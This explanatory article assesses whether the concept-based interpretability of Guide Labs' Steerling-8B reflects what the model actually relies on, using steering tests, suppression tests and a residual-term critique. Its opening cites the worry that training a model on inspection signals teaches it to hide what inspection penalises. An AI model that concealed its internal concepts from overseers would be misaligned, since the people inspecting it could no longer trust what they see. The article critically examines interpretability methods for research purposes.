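In the LessWrong post *simulus shortform*, simulus objected that fitting the model's concept activations to labels could make it appear interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Simulus calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The usual fear is that a model learns to hide whatever the inspection would penalise. This fear applies less here, because the concept loss rewards detecting a concept rather than concealing it.

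The residual makes the rest of the objection more serious. Since ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, the sum h̄ equals h whatever the other two parts are. In the "deposit" example, the labelled part could supply 5 points instead of 2 and the residual −2 instead of 1. The score would still be 6 and the model would write the same text, but "tenancy law" would appear to explain most of the score. An exact division of the score is therefore no evidence that the division is meaningful. During training, dropout on the residual and the insertion of true labels can make h̄ differ from h, so minimizing the main loss somewhat favours a useful labelled part.

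Guide Labs responds to such doubts by arguing that editing concepts changes what the model writes. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, steered the model towards 100 concepts, using 20 prompts for each. A language model scored the texts from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept and on quality. With steering, the average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the average quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

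Madsen and colleagues ran a similar test on 72 concepts and added a comparison with prompting, in which they put the concept's name and description in the prompt. The combined score in the table is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either one is low.

| Checkpoint | Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
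| End of pretraining | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| End of pretraining | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it reduced quality considerably. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score was slightly below prompting's with the earlier checkpoint.

These tests show that the labelled vectors have an effect, but not that the model normally relies on them. Steering adds a concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers before the concept module. Because h̄ equals h, the added vector reaches the output even if the module detects nothing. This happened at the end of pretraining for roughly a third of the concepts, whose detectors stayed near zero at every steering strength even though steering added the matching vector. The model evidently expressed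 those concepts along a direction that its detectors didn't respond to. Ordinary language models, which have no concept module, can also be steered by adding a suitable vector.

Mid-training addressed this by including four short phases of steering, in which the researchers added concept vectors at suitable words and used two extra losses. One loss trained the detector to respond, and the other trained the model to give more probability to words typical of the concept. This makes steering more useful but a weaker reply to the objection, because the model has now been trained both to show the right activation and to write the right words.

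In a shorter comparison on 10 billion tokens of math-rich text, the steering phases raised the concept score only slightly, from 1.208 to 1.244, so they weren't the main reason concepts came through more strongly. They raised quality more, from 0.989 to 1.139.

Suppressing a concept could be a better test of whether the model depends on it, but the method in the technical report combines two operations. It subtracts the concept's vector from the hidden states and also lowers the scores of all words that the vector makes more likely. The second operation works like a word filter and would remove "deposit" no matter which part of the network the idea came from. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that harmful answers fell from 80% to 29% after suppressing concepts and copying the activation pattern of a refusal. This is useful evidence of control, but overriding many concepts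 at once can't show what any one of them does. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to stress-test the approach.

There don't seem to be any independent evaluations of Steerling-8B yet. The language model that scored the steering tests also produced the tags from which the researchers built the concept library, so its scores aren't fully independent either. But the weights are public, so other researchers could set a single labelled concept to zero, hold û and ε fixed, and measure how often the model still writes about that concept.
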